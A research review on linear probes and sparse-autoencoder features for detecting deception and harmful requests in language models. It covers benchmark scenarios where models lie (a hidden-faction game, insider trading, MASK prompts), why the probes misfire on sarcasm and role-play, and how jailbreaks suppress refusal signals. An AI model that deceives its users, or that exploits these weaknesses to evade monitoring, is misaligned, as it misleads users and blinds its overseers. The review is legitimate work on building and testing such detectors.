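The strict definition of deception used so far covers only statements that the speaker believes are false and makes in order to mislead. The traditional definition in philosophy is broader. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives it as intentionally causing a belief that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false, so even a true statement can deceive. Berger's example is a Mr. Bronston who, when asked under oath whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had personal Swiss accounts, and his answer implied that he had not.

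The choice of definition changes which properties are constitutive ingredients and which are incidental correlates.

| Property | Strict definition | Broad definition | Example without deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying something one believes is false | Constitutive | Incidental | Sarcasm |
| Aiming to create a false belief | Constitutive | Constitutive | Under the strict definition, a misleading truth |
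| Role-play or an assigned persona | Incidental | Incidental | An actor's rehearsal |
| High stakes | Incidental | Incidental | A truthful answer about an air crash |
| Fiction | Incidental | Incidental | A novel |

The last three properties are common in deception datasets because of how researchers produce the examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains that researchers have found it hard to get the usual helpful assistant to deceive, so they often put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. A lie in this scenario also involves role-play, high stakes and fiction. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's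 Gemini 2.5 Pro, it described the agent snapping to attention, as if writing a novel.

### Probes trained on an instruction to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and coauthors published deception probes that several later papers have tested or extended. One of these, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, describes the training method. The researcher inserts a factual statement as the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict from each token's activation whether the instruction said "honest" or "deceptive".

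The method leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. A sentence about the blue whale, for example, stops at "The blue whale is the", before the words that would make it true or false. The probe therefore can't learn to detect whether the finished statement is false. To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and coauthors trained another probe on role-play, in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie. Both probes were for Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan and colleagues report that the instruction probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. This is considerable transfer, because the training statements were simple facts unrelated to trading or safety tests.

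The probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and coauthors acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception. Because the probe's score is averaged over tokens, a short lie in a long honest reply may barely raise it. Parrack and coauthors later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

### Honest replies that look deceptive

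Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on replies that resemble deception but aren't meant to fool anyone. One test is the recital from the start of the background. In others, the model completes a fact sarcastically, plays a game of "wrong answers only", or answers as a 14th-century farmer or a newly arrived alien. In still others, it paraphrases or translates a character's lie at the user's request. The table gives the share of these honest replies that each probe flagged as deceptive.

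| Test | Is the reply false? | Does the speaker believe it? | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Yes | No | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Yes | No | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | Yes | No | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Often | Yes, in character | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | Sometimes | Yes, in character | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase and translation | The original line is | The speaker doesn't assert it | Below 36% | Below 36% |

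The probes also had false positive rates of 87–100% on a set of counterfactual statements. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play framing, incorrect information or text related to deception, rather than an intent to deceive.

None of those cues fits the results well, though. If the instruction probe simply detected false statements, it should have flagged the peasant, who says that the human eye can see evil spirits. If the role-play probe simply detected role-play, it should have flagged the alien as often as the peasant. The instruction probe's results fit better with a narrower property, saying something one doesn't believe. The sarcastic remark, the wrong answer and the recital have this property, but the peasant's honest superstition and the translator's work don't.

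This explanation is only a guess from a handful of tests, and the low rates for paraphrases and translations may have a simpler cause. The examples that Gupta and colleagues print surround the lie with ordinary assistant text, such as a note that the new version conveys the same meaning. Averaging over all tokens would dilute the lie's score. The tests also contain no deceptive replies, so they can't show whether a real lie would score higher than a recital. If it did, a higher threshold might separate the two.

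Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers state what level of evidence a claim about human-like misbehaviour requires. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a specified setting, such as how often it gives false answers under pressure. Functional evidence shows that this behaviour has a consistent effect, such as misleading users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. A claim that a model uses a deception signal needs this third kind of evidence. Researchers don't have to establish the levels in order, so they could identify the cause of a narrow behaviour without first showing that it does wide harm.

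### Probes for particular kinds of deception

A general probe may also fail because a model represents several kinds of deception along different directions. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and trained one probe on each pair. They also wrote seven pairs for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and 34 pairs that varied the wording of a general instruction. The table compares the probes on ten deception datasets.

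| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contain nearly all the information needed to separate the replies within a dataset, though some of that information may be specific to that dataset.

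Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing the results makes the average look better than it would in practice. Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the gain was luck by choosing a probe on one half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about 3 datasets expected by chance, and it beat the original probe on 12.

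These checks are good evidence that the probes differ in a stable way, but they don't show that the differences correspond to kinds of deception. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the same replies, evasion fell into a group with forgery and white lies. Partial truth seems much closer to evasion than either of those, but it fell into another group with bluffing and impersonation. The seven controls formed a group of their own. Many of the probes did well on some of the generated datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a signal common to all kinds of deception may explain this.

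The largest improvement was on a MASK dataset about known facts, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The original probe tended to score honest replies above lies. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond when the model departs from its role, which in this case called for a lie. If so, it detects whether the model stays in role, which can require lying.

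### Two meanings of intent

Natarajan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that probes trained on pairs of instructions detect *intent* rather than content. Their evidence comes from 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

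The way the probes are trained makes this result likely whatever they detect. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part F from the fact and a part P from the instruction. Every fact appears once after each instruction, so the difference in means is

v = mean(F + P_deceptive) − mean(F + P_honest) = P_deceptive − P_honest

If activations were exact sums of a part from the facts and a part from the instructions, and the probe were a difference in means, the facts would cancel and changing them would make no difference. Everything that distinguishes the two instructions would remain, including the persona of a deceptive person and the mention of deception. Real activations aren't exact sums, and the probe is trained with logistic regression, so the facts could have a small effect. But a probe for persona would also depend much more on the instructions than on the facts.

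The stress tests suggest that "intent" here can mean either intending to say something false or intending someone to believe it. A sarcastic speaker has the first intention but not the second, and the instruction probe flagged nearly all the sarcasm. So the probe may detect an intention, but probably not the one that makes a statement deceptive. One gap in this argument is that Gupta and colleagues tested the original probes on Llama, not the 16 more specific probes on Gemma. Running the Gemma probes on sarcasm, games and recitals would be an easy way to test whether a better instruction solves the problem.

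### Changes of style in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. When the models were told to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, the best probe for each size had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probes for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to an average of 0.485, about chance, when the text was in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, Shakespearean English or slang. The AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model fell less, to 0.759.

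The information the probes needed was still present, because after training on ordinary text and four of the styles, they scored 0.983 and 0.979 on the other four. The original training data had evidently let the probes rely on cues that disappear when the style changes, much as Yoo and Skapars found with cues specific to role-play.

In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly even though it was instructed to lie. A perfect detector of false answers would miss these examples, so its AUROC could be at most 0.80–0.86. The probes were almost perfect, so they must have detected something that was present even when the model answered correctly, such as the instruction itself or a plan to follow it.

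*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also rejects a single deception direction. Probes that used only the first principal component had AUROCs of 0.609–0.804, while probes that used five had at least 0.908. But this comparison can't rule out a single direction, because every linear probe reads along one, and the ordinary probes had already succeeded. It shows only that the useful direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most. The probes also did poorly when transferred between factual questions, role-play and MASK, which is better evidence. Reading from the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help, so mismatched layers probably weren't the cause. The poor transfer is consistent with *related directions*, but also with the probes having learned different cues from each dataset.

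The results were evidence against another explanation, that the probes only detected the model's uncertainty about its next word, which lying might increase. The probes' scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with uncertainty, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

### Deception with and without an instruction

Most of these probes were trained on models that had been told to deceive. A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being told, so any cue that came from the instruction would be missing. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two situations in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact, and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had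 done so by fabrication (making a false claim) or by omission.

Luikham took the difference in means between deceptive and honest replies in each situation. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against about 0.011 for random directions. Both values are far above chance, but squaring them shows that each direction accounts for only 27% of the other's squared length for fabrication and 19% for omission.

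Probes also transferred, though better in one direction than in the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

Luikham suggests that a probe trained on spontaneous deception generalises better because it learned to detect subtler traces, or because its noisier labels kept it from relying on features of one situation. A simpler explanation is that a probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous examples. A probe trained on spontaneous deception has to use other features, which are still present when there is an instruction.

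The 89.3% is nevertheless some of the best evidence for a shared part. Luikham trained that probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested it on the tokens of spontaneous replies. The probe can't have learned the tone or wording of lies, because it had seen none. All the spontaneous prompts gave the model a reason to deceive, and a probe trained on their last tokens was only 53.0% accurate, so the scenario alone didn't reveal which replies would be deceptive. The model seems to represent something similar after an instruction to deceive and while deceiving on its own. That could still be an ingredient, since the true fact was in every prompt and the probe might, for example, detect that a reply will depart from it.

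Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified 99.5% of honest replies but only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. This strong bias towards "honest" suggests that the cutoffs learned from instructed examples did not suit spontaneous ones, so the directions for fabrication and omission may have transferred better than these figures imply. When the probe was trained on spontaneous examples and tested on instructed ones, accuracy was at least 92% for all three labels.

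### Steering deception in both situations

Luikham also steered the model, which addresses the causal-mechanistic claim more directly. The table gives the judge's average deception scores, from 0 to 100, for replies to spontaneous prompts.

| Kind | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
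| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

The model rarely fabricated without steering, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made the replies honest in 28 of these 29 scenarios (96.55%), and subtracting the spontaneous one did so in 25 (86.2%). Random directions of the same size did so in 35% of cases, so part of the effect was not specific to deception, but the deception directions had a much larger effect.

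The part shared by the two directions may not control deception. The cosines near 0.5 came from the replies, but the successful steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, at least at the one layer for which Luikham reports them. Two directions with almost nothing in common could each turn deception up or down. This is easier to explain if the model has several routes to a deceptive reply than if one shared signal controls them all.

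Steering could also have worked by changing an ingredient of deception, such as the tendency to say false things. Luikham didn't test whether steering made the model expect its listener to be fooled, or whether it changed how the model judged other speakers.

### Deceiving with true statements

A detector of falsehood should miss people who, like Bronston, mislead without saying anything false. Berger tested whether language models can do this and whether truth probes detect it. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For example, when asked what a hippopotamus eats, a model could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected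 by chance.

Berger then trained probes to separate true from false statements, presented either on their own or as replies in a short dialogue. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

| Model and training text | Honest | Misleading but not false | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 22.7% | 53.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama, dialogue | 7.2% | 74.2% | 83.5% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 17.5% | 47.4% | 83.5% |
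| Gemma, dialogue | 5.2% | 63.9% | 80.4% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 27.8% | 56.7% | 79.4% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 18.6% | 82.5% | 64.9% |

Berger concludes that truth probes miss some misleading answers, and that training them on dialogue helps them catch more. The first conclusion is sound. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the probes flagged about half of the misleading answers, and only about a fifth of the honest ones, even when they saw the answers without the questions. There was no deception to detect in that case, since a sentence about predators and their prey, for example, is misleading only as an answer to a question about hippos. Berger wrote the misleading answers by hand, so the probes may have been reacting to phrasing that differs from the statements they were trained on. When the question is present, the probes may also have learned to flag replies that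 fail to answer it. That would help them detect evasive lies, but they would also flag honest people who misunderstand the question.

### Features labelled "deception"

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a shortcut, because published dictionaries already contain features with labels such as "deception and betrayal". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether these features are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of a hostile faction. They gave the model a made-up record of the first rounds, told it that it was the leader, and required it to tell the other players which side it was on. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though each had only 2 to 30 trials.

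In Gemma, most features with labels about deception, manipulation or falsehood were inactive during most of the model's lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it was able to change the model's output.

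Inaccurate labels are a likely cause of this failure. Another language model writes them, and it may apply the label "deception" to a feature that is active on stories about betrayal but not when Llama itself deceives. The failure is weak evidence that Llama lacks a deception signal, since the signal may be along a direction that no feature with that label captures. Turning down one feature at a time would also miss a signal spread over several.

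DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the combined activity of all the features separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they probably separated two kinds of reply about trading.

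*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also chose features by contrast, taking the two at each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. These features were nearly all-or-nothing. One at layer 16 was active almost only after truthful instructions, and one at layer 32 almost only after deceptive ones. But picking the largest differences among thousands of features guarantees some separation, and the features may track the instruction rather than deception. Sparse-autoencoder features also seem to add little to detection. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tested one layer of Gemma 2 27B, probes on these features performed the same as or slightly worse than probes on raw activations on most datasets.

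### Beliefs, aims and mechanisms

Smith and colleagues argue that the difficulty begins with the labels in the training data. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a researcher must know what the model believes and wants. Animals' basic drives are fairly well known, so an observer can often infer a belief from an action. A language model's goals are uncertain, its beliefs change with the prompt, and in a conversation its only action is to produce more words.

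Behaviour that misleads people can also come from a simple reflex. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if the opponent could see the cards. Smith and colleagues want detectors for this last kind of deception, and see no reason to assume that it shares a mechanism with the others.

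Their experiments show how hard it is to tell a lie from a role or a changed belief. When they told Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to calling itself a Google model. When they had instead told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get it to drop that claim. They think this prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Some benchmarks have cruder faults. In DeceptionBench, Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of 150 scenarios had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to misrepresent. One of these asked the model to present a donation certificate at a tax audit but left out the fact that no donation had been made.

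Even with correct labels, researchers would need to know what to look for inside the model. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith distinguish describing a model's beliefs and aims from describing the algorithm it runs. Sometimes the two descriptions match, as when a refusal direction corresponds to a decision to refuse. But a state such as deception could also be made up of simpler states, which resembles *ingredients only*, or have several overlapping representations, which resembles *related directions*.

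Angelou and Smith add the more troubling possibility that no part of the model corresponds to the state. A chess program that searches through possible moves can identify the better of two moves, although no single variable stores that information. They compare looking for such a variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who sees all of Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. A model might deceive consistently without any part that corresponds to deception, and every probe and ablation for a deception signal would then fail.

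Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that a monitor could detect when a model says something that contradicts its belief. If it caught every lie, it would also catch strategic deception, which would be a special case of lying. Smith replied that a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate" may be much harder to find in a model than its belief about the capital of France, and that someone can mislead by saying whatever the listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true. The monitor would also miss Berger's misleading truths. Asking the model follow-up questions and checking its answers for known falsehoods, which Smith and colleagues mention, would help with those. A direct question about personal accounts would have forced Bronston to lie or admit the truth.

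The other objection was that partial solutions could be very useful even if nobody ever works out how beliefs relate to mechanisms. Smith largely accepted this and conceded that a trained probe may not need such a theory, although its training labels still depend on judgements about what the model believes. That seems right. The argument explains why labelling the examples needs as much care as building the probe, but it gives no reason to think that models lack a deception signal.

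### An experiment to separate the accounts

Existing tests change too many things at once. A lie and an honest reply usually differ in their words, and often in the instruction and the stakes as well. A better experiment would keep the reply the same and change only what makes it deceptive. Suppose a supplier's reply is always "The parcel left our warehouse on Monday." Five contexts give it different meanings:

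- *Lie.* The parcel is still on the shelf, and the supplier wants the customer to stop asking for a refund.
- *Rehearsal.* The parcel is still on the shelf, and a trainer who knows this has asked for an example of a bad excuse.
- *Misleading truth.* The parcel left on Monday but came back on Tuesday, and the supplier doesn't mention the return.
- *Honest mistake.* The parcel is still on the shelf, but the supplier's records say that it left.
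- *Honest truth.* The parcel left on Monday and is on its way.

The researcher would write each context with and without a role-play instruction, and with high and low stakes, for a total of 20 versions. They would then need to repeat this for unrelated topics, such as exam results, medical records and card games. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Activations during the reply | Removing the direction found for parcels |
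|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Probe scores follow role-play and stakes, and barely differ between the five contexts | Tone or style changes, and lies continue |
| Ingredients only | Belief and aim are readable, with no consistent leftover for lies across topics | Effects follow the ingredients that the direction contains |
| Related directions | Lies have a leftover in each topic, and these point partly the same way | Judgements about parcels suffer more than those about card games |
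| Separate signal | Lies have the same leftover in every topic | Warnings, refusals to mislead and answers about honesty get worse in every topic |

Testing the model on the misleading truth would show which definition of deception, if either, its signal fits. The signal should be absent there if it fits the strict definition, and as strong as in the lie if it fits the broad one.

Because the researcher supplies the reply, the model hasn't chosen to deceive anyone. In a second stage, the model would therefore write its own replies, with a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. To rule out habitual lying, the researcher would repeat each scenario and tell the model that the customer has already seen the warehouse records. A model that lies in order to be believed should then usually stop, whereas one that lies out of habit should continue. The researcher would count only the scenarios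 in which the model stops as strategic deception.

The final stage would steer the model with two directions, at strengths that produce equal side effects. The first would be its activations on lies minus those on honest truths, and the second its activations on rehearsals minus those on honest truths. Lies and rehearsals both involve intentionally saying something false, but only a liar aims to be believed. If both directions make the model warn customers and distrust the supplier's next message to the same degree, a signal for saying false things is enough to explain the results. If only the direction from lies does so, in both the parcel and card-game scenarios, the model distinguishes deceiving someone from reciting a false line in a script.

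## Danger: harmful requests, refusal and risk

Danger is usually easier to label than deception because a reader can often tell what would happen if someone carried out a request. But "danger" can mean at least four things in research on language models: alarming words, the harmfulness of a request (whether fulfilling it would help someone do harm), the model's tendency to refuse, and the severity of what could happen. A request for bomb-making instructions involves all four, so a probe trained on such requests could be detecting any of them. The requests in this table separate the four meanings.

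| Request | Alarming words? | Harmful to fulfil? | Does a model tend to refuse? | Could the outcome be severe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a Python process? | Yes | No | Only by mistake | No |
| How can I read my wife's messages without her noticing? | No | Yes | Often | Somewhat |
| What will tomorrow's lottery numbers be? | No | No | Often, because it can't know | No |
| My chest has felt tight since this morning. Can I wait until Monday? | No | No | No | Yes |

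### Probes that detect words and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They trained a classifier on the activation of each prompt's last token, in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But simple word-count classifiers, which had no access to the models, were 84–100% accurate on the same kind of test, and most scored above 95%.

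They then trained probes to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from one of two harmful datasets, and tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table shows how many prompts the probes flagged as harmful in the largest model of each family. Dolly contains ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
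|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A badly placed cutoff can't be the whole explanation for the probe's poor results, because it would lower the share flagged in every dataset without making the probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A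 probe that learned to detect questions would do very well in training but miss nearly every harmful instruction.

To test whether phrasing matters, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them, the probes correctly classified 83–100% as harmless. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes the question about killing a Python process.

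*False Sense of Security* concludes that the probes learned superficial patterns. That is right for these probes, but their training data didn't require them to learn more. When asked directly whether the original prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5–100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness, but it is weaker than it looks because they didn't ask about the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where relying on alarming words and phrasing would have led to the wrong answer.

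Such a probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned anything. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through its training. At each stage, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful prompts and on Alpaca prompts. The AUROC of this difference in means was about 0.9 at the start of training, when the weights were still random. A random network has no concept of harm, but different words still produce different activations in it. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts to share fewer words with the probe's training data, the early AUROC fell to about 0.6–0.8. It then rose during training and was high again in the finished model. That rise is much better evidence that the model learned something than a high score on the original prompts.

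### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A better test uses harmful and harmless requests with similar vocabulary. XSTest was designed for this and pairs harmless prompts with similar harmful ones, so the question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on seven groups of these prompts and tested them on an eighth, which used different alarming words. The probes' AUROC was 0.15–0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier.

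These were base models, trained to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests, so the probes were probably not just detecting a trained refusal. However, Tsatsos cites work that found structure related to refusal in base models too. On a second set of prompts, the probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was less consistent, at 0.03–0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they seem to detect the appearance of harm as well as harm itself.

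*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) matched topics more closely, using 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, about the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz took the difference in means between AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then tested it on the pairs. The table gives AUROCs for the main set of 70 pairs.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on matched pairs |
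|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Words or character sequences | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Difference in means, corrected for covariance | Separate collection of 43 categories | Not compared | 0.945–0.974 |
| Activation classifiers | Other matched pairs | Not compared | 0.980–0.995 |
| Words or character sequences | Other matched pairs | Not compared | 0.954–0.955 |

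The text-only classifiers fell almost to chance. The activation probes kept part of their advantage, and scored the harmful request in a pair higher 83–93% of the time. So the activations contained information about harm that carried over to new requests even when the words' usual associations did not. Publishers had modified two of the five models to refuse less, and the probes for those models also ranked most pairs correctly.

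Training on matched pairs nearly solved the problem, but it did so for the text-only classifiers too. Language models wrote the pairs, and the harmful and legitimate versions evidently still differed in vocabulary. For the three models that Schwarz compared directly, adding activations to a text-only classifier gave no measurable improvement. The probe trained on a separate collection of 43 categories ranked every pair correctly. Because it had not seen any of the pairs, it partly avoids the problem of vocabulary differences between them. However, a probe can also learn verbal clues from a broad collection, such as that "authorised" usually appears in legitimate requests.

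Testing a probe in a language it wasn't trained on removes almost all shared words. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained harmfulness probes only on English and tested them on other languages. It reports that transfer gets worse for languages with fewer resources when the harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones. A signal for harmfulness may therefore depend more on language than easy tests suggest.

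### Harmfulness is more than a readout of refusal

A probe that responds to more than the words in a request might still detect only that the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues could stop refusals by removing one direction, but acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by looking at cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

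They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that end the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the markers made models much less likely to refuse, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers. At each position, they measured whether activations for the mistaken cases were closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

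| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a harmful request | Refused, harmful | Accepted, harmless |
| Refused a harmless request | Accepted, harmless | Refused, harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection that the later position might also represent harmfulness, with the model misjudging the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. The grouping alone can't rule this out.

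Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish them. The researchers then described a request and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Now a harmful request called for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

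| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction therefore made the model refuse in one task and say "Certainly" in the other. Both responses depend on harmfulness, but a direction that only promoted refusal words would have pushed them the same way. This is good causal evidence that harmfulness is more than a readout of refusal.

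The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model still judged the request harmless. But the refusal direction also promotes words like "No", as the bomb example shows, so it might have changed the model's judgement but still forced a "No". Replacing "Certainly" and "No" with arbitrary letters, and swapping the letters in half of the trials, would solve this problem.

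The experiment also doesn't show what the harmfulness direction is made of. A mixture of directions for weapons, illegality and hostility, added to a request for a cake recipe, could also make the model both refuse and answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues have ruled out the simple explanation that the direction represents refusal, but not *ingredients only*.

Attacks on models provide further evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals can change independently, which they should not do if harmfulness were only a readout of refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after they retrained a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) adds that some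 attacks suppress the harmfulness direction instead, and that different classes of attack occupy different regions of the plane formed by the two directions.

### High-stakes conversations

A conversation can be dangerous without containing a harmful request, for example when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. It took more care over the training data than most studies of harmful requests do.

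McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations and write messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded examples rated from 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also used a classifier based on word frequencies to find and remove examples whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". A probe that only detects dramatic language would misclassify one of the remaining low-stakes examples, in which the writer complains that everyone is starving in agony while a group of friends decides where to have dinner.

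The probes were tested on six dissimilar datasets, which included medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to make models misbehave. Each dataset contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so a probe could not do well merely by favouring the more common label. The best probes, reading a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, had an average AUROC above 0.91, which shows substantial transfer from artificial messages to mostly human-written text.

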